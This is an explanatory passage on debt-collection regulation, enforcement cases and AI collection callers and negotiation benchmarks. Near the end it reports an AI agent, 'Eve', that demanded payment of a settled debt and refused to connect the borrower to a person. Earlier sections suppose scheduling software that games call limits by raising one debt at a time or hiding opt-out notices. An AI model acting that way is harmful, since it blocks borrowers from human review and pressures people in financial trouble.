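Either side can rebut the presumption in court. If a collector calls once on Wednesday and six times on Friday, the total is only seven, but Friday's calls are evidence of harassment. So are two unanswered calls within five minutes, and further calls to someone who has said the debt is not theirs. A collector that makes too many calls can argue that one of the calls completed a settlement discussion after the line dropped, or warned the borrower about a late fee the creditor would charge the next day.

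A "one-time only" discount does not excuse an extra call if the collector could have offered the same discount later in the month. Otherwise, software that chooses both offers and calls could create artificial deadlines to justify calling again.

### Times, places and requests to stop

Other parts of the regulation also apply to texts and emails. Under the CFPB's *§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection*, collectors should assume that any time before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. where the borrower lives is inconvenient. If a borrower has a phone number from the Eastern time zone and an address in the Pacific zone, the collector has to allow for both, which leaves 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern time. For a text or email, the relevant time is when the collector sends it.

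Collectors must also avoid contacting a borrower at times and places that they know, or should know, are inconvenient for that person. In one example, the lender's notes show that a borrower cannot be disturbed on Tuesdays and Thursdays, so the agency has to avoid those days. Software that picks the hour with the best predicted response therefore needs access to what borrowers have said, including what they told the previous firm.

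A borrower can end phone calls just by telling the collector to "stop calling". Every text and email must clearly explain a simple way to opt out, such as replying "STOP". To end nearly all contact about a debt, the borrower must ask in writing, which can be by email if the collector accepts email from borrowers.

### Why the CFPB chose seven

The CFPB first considered a stricter rule. An early outline would have allowed six attempts a week across all channels, with no more than three through any one channel, until the collector reached the borrower. After that, the limit would have dropped to three attempts a week. The CFPB's formal proposal, *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2019), replaced this with a firm limit of seven calls a week per debt and no numerical limit on messages.

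The rulemaking drew more than 14,000 comments, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues Final Rule*. Most commenters who discussed the seven-call limit opposed it, some as too high and others as too low. According to the CFPB's 2020 notice explaining the final rule, consumer advocates wanted three attempts a week per person, and more than a thousand commenters wanted two. Industry groups said that people have several phone numbers and rarely answer. One group cited a member that needed 20 attempts on average to reach someone, and one collector put the figure at 50 to 75.

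These estimates come from firms with an interest in making more calls, but even if they are accurate, they are a weak argument against a lower limit. Making 20 attempts takes just under three weeks at seven calls a week and nearly seven weeks at three. The lower limit delays contact but does not prevent it, though the delay may add interest and fees.

A member of the Federal Trade Commission, another US regulator, argued that each unanswered call makes the next one less useful to the borrower but more valuable to the collector because of the stress it causes. A collector can therefore benefit from making a seventh call even when it is no longer useful to the borrower.

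The CFPB kept the threshold at seven attempts a week. It also applied the threshold to calls made to other people to find a borrower, which it explained as a balance between the collector's need to reach the right person and the harassment such calls can cause. Judged by the CFPB's own survey, this balance favors collectors, because most people objected to far fewer than seven attempts a week. Few people reported more than seven attempts, so the threshold would have directly reduced contact for a small minority at most.

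The agency replaced the firm limit with presumptions. Some industry commenters had objected that the 1977 law depends on a collector's intent, which no fixed number of calls can prove. Consumer advocates had pointed out that a firm limit would also protect a collector who made all seven calls in a row. A presumption that either side can rebut partly answers both complaints, but it gives everyone less certainty.

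The presumptions were still in force in August 2026. The CFPB's latest regulatory agenda consists mostly of plans to loosen or reconsider existing rules, but it does not change the call frequencies, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). The agency plans to revise the test that determines which large debt collectors it supervises. If fewer firms met the test, the CFPB would examine fewer call logs under the same rule. Borrowers could still sue, though someone who ignores unknown numbers may not know how many times a collector has called.

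### When a limit becomes a quota

Nothing keeps an optimizer well below a call limit unless extra calls lower its score. In the invented example above, a firm that paid 5 cents per call did best with seven calls. If the firm makes those calls within a week, a weekly limit of seven changes nothing. A limit of three would spare the borrower four calls and cost the firm €1.80.

One nonprofit warned the CFPB that a firm limit might encourage collectors to call the maximum number of times, perhaps more than they had before. The best available evidence on what happened comes from *Evaluating Regulation F* (Ron-El and Kuehnhoff, 2022), which surveyed 117 consumer advocates, most of them lawyers, about six months after the rule took effect and interviewed 22. Of the 59 who answered a question about call frequency, 39 thought collectors were generally complying and nine thought they were not.

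An attorney in Indiana described clients who complained of daily calls. Their phone records showed six calls in seven days, a pause of several days, and then six more. The attorney had seen two collectors do this. The pattern suggests that these collectors planned their calls around the limit, but it does not show that the limit led them to call more, since they may have called even more often before.

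The seven-day wait could also change how collectors use each conversation. After speaking with a borrower, the collector loses a week of calls about that debt, and software that plans ahead would take that loss into account. It might press harder for a promise before the borrower hangs up, or it might choose a better time to call or prepare a more useful offer. These are inferences from the rule, and the survey did not test them.

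### Four debts, 28 calls

Regulation F counts calls separately for each debt. In the CFPB's example, an agency is collecting a medical debt and two credit card debts from the same person. It makes 21 unanswered calls in a week, assigns seven to each debt, and is still presumed to have complied. With four such debts, it could make 28 calls a week, an average of four a day. The exception is student loans, where all loans serviced under one account number count as a single debt.

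The agency doesn't have to decide in advance which debt a call is about. It can count an unanswered call toward any one of the debts, even if it meant to discuss several, so an optimizer could treat the 28 calls as a single weekly allowance. The same counting rule applies when the agency leaves a limited-content message, a voicemail that gives a business name and a number to call but does not mention a debt. According to the CFPB's *Debt Collection Rule FAQs*, leaving only this kind of message does not break the ban on revealing a debt to others.

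The wait after a conversation also applies to each debt separately. If the agency and the borrower discuss all four debts on Monday, the agency would be presumed to violate the rule if it called about any of them in the next six days. If they discuss only one, the agency can still make up to 21 calls about the other three. Software designed to keep as many calls available as possible would therefore raise one debt at a time, even though someone short of money needs a plan that covers all four. The survey contains no reports of this tactic.

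A court could still find that 28 calls amounted to harassment, but the borrower would have to prove it from the pattern or content of the calls. A borrower with one debt could rely on the presumption after the eighth call.

Many people have more than one debt in collection. In the CFPB's survey, 57% of people contacted about a debt had heard about two to four debts and 15% about five or more, though the debts were probably often with different firms. A worker at a South Dakota nonprofit told Ron-El and Kuehnhoff that its clients normally had five to ten accounts, so the restriction did little for them. An attorney in North Carolina said a single collector might hold seven accounts for one person.

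Such accounts show that collectors are often allowed more than seven calls, but not how often they make them. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how often this happens. The National Consumer Law Center's *FDCPA Litigation Using New Reg F* describes several complaints alleging more than seven calls in a week, and notes that a collector handling three of a person's debts is allowed three times as many calls. A person with several debts may therefore have no claim based on frequency alone, so the lawsuits would leave out many of the people who receive the most calls.

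### From calls to messages

When the law restricts calls, a collector can send texts and emails instead. Many commenters asked the CFPB to cap the number of these too, and some pointed out that messages cost almost nothing to send. The agency declined, saying that few collectors used electronic messages and that it lacked enough information to choose a cap. It also doubted that sending excessive messages would be profitable.

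Texts and emails are still subject to the general ban on harassment. According to the commentary, a collector probably violates it by sending numerous unwanted texts a day for several days. Seven unanswered calls in a week may also become harassment if the collector sends several unwanted emails. Neither example gives a total that software could use as a limit, so a firm has to choose its own, and an optimizer scored on recovery would tend to set a high one.

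The survey suggests that collectors started sending more texts and emails after the rule took effect. Of the 48 advocates who answered a question about texts, 27 had seen more and three had seen fewer. For emails, 21 of 48 had seen more and four had seen fewer. An attorney in Illinois described one collector that sent emails every day.

This is the best-supported of the predicted shifts, but its cause is uncertain. Collectors also changed their practices during the pandemic, and Regulation F made texts and emails less risky by setting out when they could be used. Some of the increase might have happened even without limits on calls.

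Whether borrowers are better off depends partly on the channel. Industry groups say people like being able to answer when it suits them, and attorneys generally reported that emails caused their clients little distress. But several said their clients found texts upsetting because they are hard to ignore and other people may see them.

Opting out gives borrowers some control and gives collectors a reason for restraint, since a firm that sends too many texts may lose the right to send any more to that number. This works only if borrowers notice the option and collectors honor it. The rule requires the opt-out notice to be clear and conspicuous, but an attorney in Tennessee said that in emails it usually came in small print after the signature. An optimizer that tested layouts could select this one because fewer people would opt out.

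Most advocates who answered a question about requests to stop a particular type of contact said collectors generally ignored those requests. In some of the lawsuits described by the National Consumer Law Center, borrowers allege the same about texts and emails. These are claims by borrowers and their lawyers, so they do not show how common the problem is among all collectors.

Collectors could also sue sooner, as some industry commenters warned. The recent rise in lawsuits is not good evidence of this, because suing has also become cheaper.

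### Stricter numbers and broader duties

Other governments have closed some of these gaps. Massachusetts allows two contacts in seven days for each debt, counts texts as well as calls, and applies the limit to lenders collecting their own debts. In a 2018 case against the retailer Target, the state's highest court held that a creditor could not avoid the limit by choosing not to leave voicemails. Ron-El and Kuehnhoff note that Washington State also includes texts and emails in its limits. South Korea's personal debtor protection law, in force since October 2024, allows seven contacts in seven days per debt, the same number as the CFPB, but also counts visits and messages.

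Lowering the limit on contacts helps less than it seems to if the limit still applies to each debt separately. The table shows how many contacts a single collector could make in a week under three approaches.

| Debts with one collector | Regulation F: seven calls per debt | Massachusetts: two calls or texts per debt | Advocates' proposal: three calls per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
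| 4 | 28 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 56 | 16 | 3 |

Massachusetts has the strictest of the three limits for someone with one debt. A limit of three calls per person is much stricter for someone with four debts, but it does not count texts. None of these approaches limits the total number of contacts from several collectors, because each firm counts only its own.

The United Kingdom relies more on the results firms produce. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending, sets no weekly limit on calls. Its rules require firms to show forbearance to customers in difficulty, which can mean reducing interest or accepting smaller payments. They also forbid firms from pressuring customers to repay in unreasonably large amounts or to borrow in order to repay. The Chinese lender's automated caller, which told a borrower to ask family and friends for money, would probably break the rule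 on borrowing with its first call, which a limit on the number of calls would still allow.

Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and monitor the results. In principle, this covers most of what Regulation F does not count. A lender could not defend a damaging contact policy just by showing that it had moved from calls to texts, and it would be expected to notice if its software kept obtaining promises to pay that borrowers could not afford.

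The weakness of such a duty is that someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome and how to measure it. A firm might count complaints, which most unhappy borrowers never make, or the share of customers on a repayment plan, which is little evidence that they can afford it. Feelings of harassment were also still widespread under the UK's earlier rules on fair treatment, according to a 2023 poll by the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute.

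A limit on calls is much easier to build into software than a duty to avoid foreseeable harm, because the limit is easy to verify from a log, while the duty first has to be translated into something measurable. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes an automated caller for debt collection in Thailand. A typical setup had 35 constraints, drawn from the law and from the creditor's own procedures. Software could check only eight of them automatically, and the other 27 were written instructions.

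The two approaches can work together. A limit per person across all channels would stop the most frequent contact even if a firm's estimates of harm were wrong, and a broader duty would cover what the firm says and the payments it demands. Comparing countries will not easily show which approach protects borrowers better, because countries also differ in their courts, welfare systems and lending practices.

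### Does weaker collection make credit scarcer?

The main objection to restricting collectors is that lenders who recover less from people who default may charge all borrowers more or refuse to lend to riskier applicants. Industry commenters made this argument against Regulation F.

In an invented example, a lender makes 100 loans of $1,000 and ten borrowers default. The lender normally recovers 20% of what they owe, or $2,000, but a new restriction reduces this to 18%, or $1,800. To make up the $200, it has to charge the other 90 borrowers about $2.20 more each. In a riskier group where 40 people default, the same change costs the lender $800, and the remaining 60 have to pay about $13 more each. The increase is therefore largest for people who already find credit expensive, and a lender that cannot raise its rates may reject them.

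Fedaseyeu (2020), in *Debt Collection Agencies and the Supply of Consumer Credit*, tested this by comparing US states as their laws changed. Each additional restriction on outside collectors reduced the number of collectors per person by about 16% and the number of new credit cards and similar accounts by about 2%. Lenders also recovered less on overdue card debt. The restrictions had no clear effect on secured loans, which fits the theory because lenders that can repossess a car or a house depend less on collectors.

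If 1,000 people in a state would otherwise have opened a new account, a 2% reduction means about 20 of them did not. Later studies also found that restrictions reduce access to credit, but they differ on how much this matters. Romeo and Sandler (2021), in *The Effect of Debt Collection Laws on Access to Credit*, found that restrictions made credit harder to get and more expensive, but only slightly. Fonseca (2023), in *Less Mainstream Credit, More Payday Borrowing?*, compared people in states that tightened their laws with people in neighboring states that did not. Where laws were tightened, access to ordinary credit fell and people took out more payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive.

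Fonseca's result is the strongest reason to take the objection seriously. A borrower who gets fewer calls but pays far more for the next loan may be worse off. The people who lose access to credit may also be different from those who get fewer calls, in which case the limits protect one group of poorer borrowers by harming another.

However, these studies provide little evidence about limits on calls in particular. State laws also cover matters such as licensing and the evidence a collector needs in court, and a rule that makes it harder to sue could reduce recoveries much more than one that prevents a few unanswered calls. In the 2018 Dutch trial, the agency made about a fifth fewer calls per debtor and showed no sign of collecting less. If the calls that a limit prevents bring in almost nothing, lenders have little reason to charge more.

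The lost credit is also hard to value. Some borrowers would have used it to get through a bad month and repaid it without trouble. Others would have defaulted and faced the lawsuits and large settlements that did so much damage in Missouri. A count of new accounts does not distinguish between these two groups.

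## What do enforcement cases show about collectors' targets?

Regulators have penalized firms for calling too often, making false threats and agreeing to repayment plans that borrowers could not afford. None of the cases described here was about a contact policy that software had learned from data, and none involved an AI caller. Some show how employees behaved at firms that taught or paid them to get payments quickly. Automated systems caused the harm in two of the five main cases, but one involved a savings app and the other a government program, so they are included only as comparisons.

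| Case | What went wrong | Target or incentive | Remedy | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Global Solutions (US, 2013) | Repeated calls, some after requests to stop | None named | $3.2 million penalty | None announced |
| ACE Cash Express (US, 2014) | False threats and pressure to borrow again | Instruction to "create a sense of urgency" | $5 million in refunds, $5 million penalty | Neither admitted nor denied the findings |
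| TSB (UK, 2024) | Unaffordable repayment plans | Bonuses based partly on plans agreed per hour | £99.9 million in redress, £10.9 million penalty | Accepted the findings |
| Hello Digit (US, 2022, savings app) | Automatic transfers that overdrew accounts | None named | Repayment of overdraft charges, $2.7 million penalty | None announced |
| Robodebt (Australia, from 2015, government program) | Demands for money that people did not owe | Budget savings for the government, commission for collectors | A$746 million repaid, A$1.751 billion written off | Government conceded that its method had no sufficient legal basis |

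### Too many calls

In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Expert Global Solutions, which it described as the world's largest debt collector. The agency alleged that the company and its subsidiaries called people several times a day, kept calling after being asked to stop, and called workplaces where they knew the employer prohibited such calls. They also allegedly pursued people who denied owing the debt, without checking whether they owed it.

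The $3.2 million penalty was the FTC's largest against an outside collector at the time. The company had revenue of more than $1.2 billion in 2011, so the penalty was less than one day's revenue. An executive at one subsidiary said it had worked hard for several years on compliance and fair treatment, according to ABA Journal's *Debt collector agrees to pay record FTC fine of $3.2M*.

The FTC did not name a bonus scheme or calling target in its announcement. Agencies typically earn a share of what they collect, which could explain this company's frequent calls, but that is an inference. The settlement covered the company's conduct, requiring it to record at least 75% of its collection calls, starting a year after the order, and keep the recordings for 90 days. When someone disputed a debt, it had to close the account or stop collecting until it had investigated.

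A numerical limit on calls makes excessive calling easier to prove. The debt collector Credence Resource Management settled with Colorado in March 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser announces settlement with Texas-based debt collection company* (2026). Caton (2026) reports in *State Watch* that the state alleged the company sent letters that appeared to come from a medical provider and made more calls than federal rules allow. An investigator can check the allegation about calls against a call log, but would find no such violation if software kept the number of calls just below the limit.

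### False urgency

In its training manuals, the payday lender ACE Cash Express made it collectors' goal to "create a sense of urgency", according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2014). Some collectors did this by calling too often, telling other people about the debt, or falsely threatening borrowers with lawsuits and criminal prosecution. ACE did not sue borrowers or refer them for prosecution, and it did not let its outside agencies do so.

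ACE had set a general aim, and some collectors found their own ways to pursue it. The CFPB quotes no instruction to make false threats. In-house collectors told borrowers that an outside agency would add fees and report them to national credit bureaus, although ACE's contracts with those agencies prohibited both. One collector told borrowers that the "FDCPA Department" would not let him postpone a transfer to an agency, but ACE had no such department.

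Some collectors also pushed borrowers who could not repay to take out a new loan. A diagram in the training manual showed lending as a cycle in which the borrower spends the loan, cannot repay it, enters collection and then applies for another loan. In a hypothetical case, a borrower pays off a $300 debt with a new $300 loan that carries a $45 fee. The old debt would count as fully repaid in a recovery rate, although the borrower now owes $345.

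The CFPB found this use of urgency "abusive", a legal term that here meant taking unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their own interests. The case followed a joint examination by the CFPB and a Texas regulator, according to Mondaq's *The CFPB’s Most Recent Consent Order*. ACE had to pay refunds and a penalty, record and monitor its collection calls, and stop encouraging overdue borrowers to pay off one loan and take out another.

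According to insideARM's *CFPB Announces $10 million Debt Collection Action Against Payday Lender*, ACE said that Deloitte, an accounting firm it had hired, reviewed a random sample of its calls and found that more than 96% met the relevant standards. Even if that figure is accurate, many borrowers could have been mistreated. If 4% of calls fell short at random, someone who received 20 calls would have a 56% chance of at least one bad call. However, a few collectors may have made most of the bad calls, so fewer borrowers may have received them.

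### Repayment plans that borrowers could not afford

The best-documented targets are those of TSB, a UK bank. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers TSB's treatment of customers in financial difficulty between June 2014 and March 2020. Staff who collected on Whistletree loans, a mortgage portfolio TSB acquired in 2016, could earn a quarterly bonus based on four measures. Two were the quality of conversations and whether repayment plans were sustainable. From July 2018 to July 2020, the other two were the number of plans agreed per hour and the size of the agreed payments relative to the normal monthly payment. Some of TSB's other collection staff had targets for average call length.

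Counting plans per hour is much like counting promises to pay. An employee who spends 20 minutes on each call going through the customer's budget can agree up to three plans an hour, while one who skips the budget and takes ten minutes can agree up to six. Skipping the budget may also produce larger payments, because nobody has worked out what the customer can afford.

Even a completed budget did not always protect the customer. In one Whistletree case, an employee removed £20 a month for children's clothes and £50 a month for emergencies from the budget, which made the customer look £70 a month better off. The employee also suggested replacing the son's school meals with packed lunches to save money, but the customer refused. The customer did agree to the plan, unlike the false promises for which the Chinese lender fines its callers.

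The FCA required TSB to appoint an independent reviewer, who examined 400 cases and judged 219 (55%) unfair. The reviewer found measurable financial losses in 121 cases, averaging about £246 where the amount could be calculated. In 37 cases, staff had set up plans that were unaffordable or unsustainable.

The FCA calls the effect of the bonuses "unclear". The reviewer judged 63% of Whistletree cases unfair, compared with 52% of TSB's other cases, as one would expect if the hourly target did harm. But Whistletree staff could also agree plans without a full budget in more situations. The sample covered October 2013 to September 2020, and the hourly target lasted for only two of those years. The reviewer also found problems with training, computer systems and policies, including a rule that some mortgage customers had to make a payment before TSB would offer them help.

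TSB's own tests had missed most of this. Each month, the bank checked a sample of individual contacts with customers and rated 87% to 98% of the outcomes fair. A series of contacts can be unfair even if each one looks acceptable. In one case, employees on four calls did not question whether a customer could afford the plan. On the fifth, the customer said they were paying from savings that were running out and had sold their car to keep up. TSB then agreed to another three-month plan.

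Besides looking at only one contact at a time, the tests missed problems within single contacts. In 45% of the cases the reviewer judged unfair, at least one cause lay in a single call, letter or other action, so better tests of individual contacts should have caught many of these cases.

TSB accepted the reviewer's findings and paid redress to about 233,000 customers, an average of roughly £430 each. Its penalty would have been £15.6 million if it had not settled early. The FCA fined the bank even though it accepted that the breaches were inadvertent, so a UK regulator can act against unfair treatment without proving intent. TSB used an automated dialer and sorted accounts into risk bands, but the case did not concern how software chose whom to contact.

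### An algorithm that overdrew accounts

Hello Digit's savings app misjudged what people could afford, though it did not collect debts. Customers paid $5 a month for the app, which analyzed their checking accounts and decided when and how much to transfer to savings. According to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*, the transfers routinely overdrew customers' accounts. The company had received nearly 70,000 requests to reimburse overdraft charges since 2017. Some customers may have made several requests and others none, so this is not a count of the people affected.

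The CFPB based its finding on Hello Digit's promises, so it did not need to establish what the algorithm was designed to maximize. The company said the app "never transfers more than you can afford" and guaranteed that it would not cause overdrafts. The agency found these statements deceptive, along with its promises to reimburse overdraft charges and not to keep interest on customers' money. It ordered Hello Digit to pay the reimbursement requests the company had wrongly refused.

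This reasoning would help only some borrowers, because a collector that takes a payment on payday and leaves the borrower without enough for rent has usually not promised to avoid this. A regulator could more easily challenge a firm that advertised contacting people only when they could afford to pay. The case shows that a company is still responsible for what it says about its software even when the software chooses each transaction.

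### Debts that people did not owe

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. It compared the income they had reported with their annual tax records and automatically generated a debt notice if the two did not match. It estimated what someone had earned in each two-week period by averaging their annual income.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. The software would average that income over the whole year and count A$1,000 for every two weeks, including the period on benefits, when the person earned nothing. The government launched the scheme even though, according to *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* (O'Brien and Chen, 2024), pilot tests had found errors in 95% of cases, and most of the errors overstated the debt.

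The department in charge referred A$955 million of these debts to private collection agencies, which recovered A$97 million, according to The New Daily (2023). Three agencies earned A$11.6 million in commission, or about 12 cents for each dollar recovered. At that rate, a collector would earn A$360 if someone paid a A$3,000 debt in full, but nothing if it found that the debt was wrong.

The department gave agencies extra time to collect the rest of a debt if they had recovered part of it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. This gave agencies another reason to get a small payment quickly, much as callers at the Chinese lender could keep a case longer by recording a promise. The department also required collectors to warn people about the severe measures it could take if they did not pay.

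These facts come from a royal commission, a public inquiry with no power to impose penalties. According to YourLifeChoices, the commission found that the department had designed and closely managed the collection process, and it did not find that the private agencies had acted unlawfully. One agency pointed out that it had no part in assessing the debts. However, O'Brien and Chen note that a parliamentary committee had heard evidence that collectors made repeated, threatening calls and threatened to seize people's wages, which private collectors had no power to do.

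The government had its own target. Projected savings were a major reason it included the scheme in the 2015 budget, before officials had properly tested it. The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million but cost A$971 million, including closure costs. In 2020 the government conceded that averaging was "not sufficient under law". It then repaid about 381,000 people and later stopped using private agencies to collect welfare debts.

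Unlike the systems in the Dutch trials, Robodebt's software calculated the debts using a fixed formula and did not learn when to call. Better-timed calls would have made the outcome worse by collecting more money that people did not owe.

### Why a few cases cannot show how common abuse is

Investigators can obtain bonus rules, training manuals and full account histories, which outside researchers rarely see. Enforcement cases are therefore good evidence that a firm had a particular target and that abuses took place there. They are weaker evidence that the target caused the abuses, because regulators do not usually publish similar detail on firms that used the same bonuses but treated customers well.

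Enforcement cases also provide little evidence of how often abuse happens, even within one firm. At TSB, about 90% of customers who fell behind soon caught up by themselves, and the reviewer deliberately focused on those who took longer. If the 55% rate applied to all the remaining 10% and TSB treated everyone else fairly, only 5.5% of all cases would have been unfair. The true figure could be higher, since some who caught up quickly may also have faced unfair pressure.

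Regulators choose which firms to investigate, often because of complaints or earlier warnings, so the firms they penalize are not a random sample. Many cases also end in settlements. The claims against Expert Global Solutions never went to trial, and ACE neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Enforcement is also slow. Investigations that the FCA closed in 2023/24 took an average of 42 months, although one into Volkswagen Finance took only 13. TSB's penalty came more than four years after the period it covered. In Australia, the government conceded that averaging was unlawful almost six years before the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its investigation of people referred by the royal commission. A lack of cases about newer collection software is therefore poor evidence that the software is harmless.

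Recent action on lending apps has not clarified collectors' targets. Hudson Cook's *State Watch* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the city of Baltimore accuses a digital lending platform of trapping people in a "cycle of debt". The claims, still unproven, concern how the company marketed expensive loans, not how it decided whom to contact about late payments.

### Why a learned policy would be hard to challenge

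Software that learns when and how to contact borrowers could do harm that no individual borrower could prove. Suppose a lender has 100,000 late borrowers, and 20% of them would miss a rent payment under its old rules. New software times its calls for payday, and the figure rises to 22%, though each borrower's record contains only a few polite calls at lawful times. The software has caused 2,000 more people to miss their rent, but nobody can tell which of the 22,000 who missed it would otherwise have paid.

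A randomized comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point change if the lender put about 6,500 borrowers under the new policy and kept another 6,500 under the old one. The lender would also need to find out whether these borrowers had paid their rent, which its own records don't include. A regulator who checked 400 files, as TSB's reviewer did, would be very unlikely to detect the change.

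Investigators would also have no equivalent of ACE's manual to examine. A reward formula like the one Mark and colleagues used contains no instruction to harass anyone, and the developers might not know that their software had learned to put the most pressure on people who were afraid of losing their jobs.

This gap may matter less than it seems. The formula is a written target, and a regulator could examine it as the FCA examined TSB's bonus rules. Regulators also don't always need to prove intent. Under the law that the CFPB applied to ACE, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. A regulator could apply this test to software without finding an order to harass, but it would still have to show the injury.

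The firm would hold most of the evidence. A borrower can save voicemails and texts, but cannot see the software's objective, the alternatives it evaluated or how it treated other people. Firms may also retrain their software often. Unless a firm saves each version, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct two years later why the firm called someone. The recordings that Expert Global Solutions had to keep for 90 days would show what its collectors said, but not why the company chose to call a particular person.

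The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions, and considering whether to create a body to audit them. These proposals do not cover private lenders. To audit a learned policy, auditors would also need the trained model and a record of its past decisions. They could then run the model on sample accounts to see whom it contacted most. Following each account from the first missed payment to the end would avoid repeating the mistake in TSB's tests.

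An audit like this could reveal heavy pressure on certain borrowers, but not how it affected them. Measuring the effects would require data on their other bills and, ideally, a holdout group. The lender would normally have to set up that group itself, and the results could become evidence against it.

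## What changes when a language model talks to the borrower?

Software that schedules calls chooses among a few actions, and a person or a fixed script supplies the words. A language model that holds the conversation also decides what to say and what to agree to. In two studies involving Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, models negotiate a discount, the share of the debt due first, the number of days to pay that share, and the number of months to pay the rest. The more recent study, by Yang and colleagues, allows 5,880 combinations of these terms. New York's tax-collection system had only a handful of actions, such as a call, a letter or a warrant.

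The model also chooses the words used to pressure borrowers. Yang and colleagues give theirs nine strategies, which they drew from 1,000 real conversations between collectors and debtors. One strategy is to listen and acknowledge the person's feelings, and another is to describe what legal action could do to their credit, job and assets. A manager can read a script before anyone uses it, but a model can write new sentences for each borrower unless its developers restrict it to approved ones, as one Thai voice agent's developers do.

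The biggest difference may be the information the software can collect during the call. The Chinese lender's scripted callers could only sort replies into seven categories, whereas a language model can ask follow-up questions. In one simulated conversation, a debtor called Kelly explains that her employer has delayed her wages. She earns 180 yuan (about $25) a day, has 2,500 yuan in assets, and spends almost everything on rent, utilities, food and transport. Few lenders have these details in their databases. A model could use them to offer Kelly a smaller payment, or to work out the most she could pay this week.

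### AI callers in late 2026

Companies already use AI callers to collect real debts. Wired's *AI Is Taking Over the Most Cursed Job in the World*, published in May 2026, describes a call that "Eve", an AI agent for the collection company ProCollect, made to a man named Ben. Eve asked whether he wanted to use a card or bank transfer to pay $266 he had owed a former landlord, a debt he had settled five months earlier.

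The agent refused to connect Ben to a person, according to Futurism, a technology news site that retold the story. He tested its limits and drew it into a sexual role-play about his debt before the call went to an employee, who confirmed that he owed nothing. An employee working from the same outdated record might also have demanded payment. But the agent, which could talk about almost anything else, couldn't confirm that Ben owed nothing, so he had to get past it to reach someone who could.

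Several later reports are based on this one article. *Искусственный интеллект стал коллектором* (Рудич, 2026), a June report on a Russian-language news site, credits Wired and repeats Ben's story. It also states that complaints about such errors are rising fast, but gives no figures.

Altur, a startup whose cofounder spoke to Wired, already places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month with AI agents. In a launch post on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, Altur says it collected more than $6 million for banks in its first six months in Mexico. Another startup, CollectWise, promises on the same site to "maximize liquidation rates", recover twice as much debt and cut collection costs by 80%. These are sales claims, and neither post gives a comparison group. The CollectWise pitch is still evidence that the company thinks its customers want a higher recovery rate at a lower cost.

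Many AI phone agents probably do not negotiate. *How AI Can Make Third-Party Collections More Consumer-Centric*, by the collection company TrueAccord, describes agents that answer incoming calls, check who is calling and set up payments. Agents that make calls can confirm the borrower's identity, explain the account and "in some cases" negotiate. The number of AI calls therefore does not show how often software sets the terms.

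David (2026) reports in *AI Debt Collection Flaws* that a researcher found two security flaws in Credit Nirvana, an AI collection platform in India, that exposed 315,000 call recordings and 6.6 million accounts. Some accounts contained identity cards and full credit reports. The company fixed both flaws on June 2, 2026, the day it learned of them, and David found no report that anyone else had used them. The risk grows as AI callers ask better questions, because asking why someone cannot pay may record an illness, a divorce or a lost job.

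### A test with 975 synthetic debts

Public evidence on how well language models negotiate with debtors comes mainly from simulations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, built 975 synthetic debt records that resemble those of a large financial technology company. They gave each debtor a reason for falling behind, along with estimated assets, income and expenses. The collector could see the debt but not the debtor's finances.

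One language model played every debtor, and 14 models took turns as the collector on the 390 records set aside for testing. Two finance professionals also did the task for comparison. The two sides reached an agreement when they accepted all four terms. The researchers then projected the debtor's assets under the plan for the next two years, and counted the negotiation as a success only if those assets stayed above 500 yuan. In one example, a six-month plan fails because it pushes the debtor's assets below zero, while plans of 12 and 18 months do not.

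Wang and colleagues report separate scores for the creditor and the debtor. Half of the recovery index depends on how much of the debt the creditor recovers and how many debtors could complete their plans. The other half depends on speed, so a slow plan loses points even if the debtor repays everything. The debtor health index falls when debtors spend more days with very low assets or when their assets fluctuate more.

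| Collector | Debt recovered | Average days to recover a quarter | Average days with assets under 2,000 yuan | Recovery index | Debtor health index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 98.5% | 17 | 3.8 | 0.870 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 27 | 6.2 | 0.844 | 0.580 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.2% | 46 | 2.8 | 0.732 | 0.793 |

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The professionals recovered more money than any model, and faster, yet only two of the 14 models left debtors in better financial health than they did. Higher recovery therefore did not require worse outcomes for debtors here, and a collector who matches the plan to the person may do better on both. But two professionals are a very small sample, and they were negotiating with software.

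The health scores also call for some caution. The weights printed in the paper reproduce GPT-4o's recovery score exactly, but they give it a health score of about 0.82, not the published 0.580. The comparisons below use the published scores.

### How one weight reverses the ranking

Wang and colleagues combine the two indices into a single score with a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers:

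combined score = 1 ÷ (recovery weight ÷ recovery index + health weight ÷ health index)

The paper's appendix describes recovery as counting twice as much as debtor health. The formula printed there must be wrong, because it gives GPT-4o a score of 1.24, which is higher than both of the numbers being averaged. The published scores fit the standard version of the formula, which gives recovery a weight of 0.8 and debtor health 0.2, so recovery counts four times as much.

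For GPT-4o, the published weighting gives:

1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 0.844 + 0.2 ÷ 0.580) = 1 ÷ 1.293 = 0.774

Equal weights give:

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.844 + 0.5 ÷ 0.580) = 1 ÷ 1.454 = 0.688

That change moves GPT-4o from second place among the 14 models to thirteenth. Qwen-2.5-7B moves the other way, from thirteenth to second.

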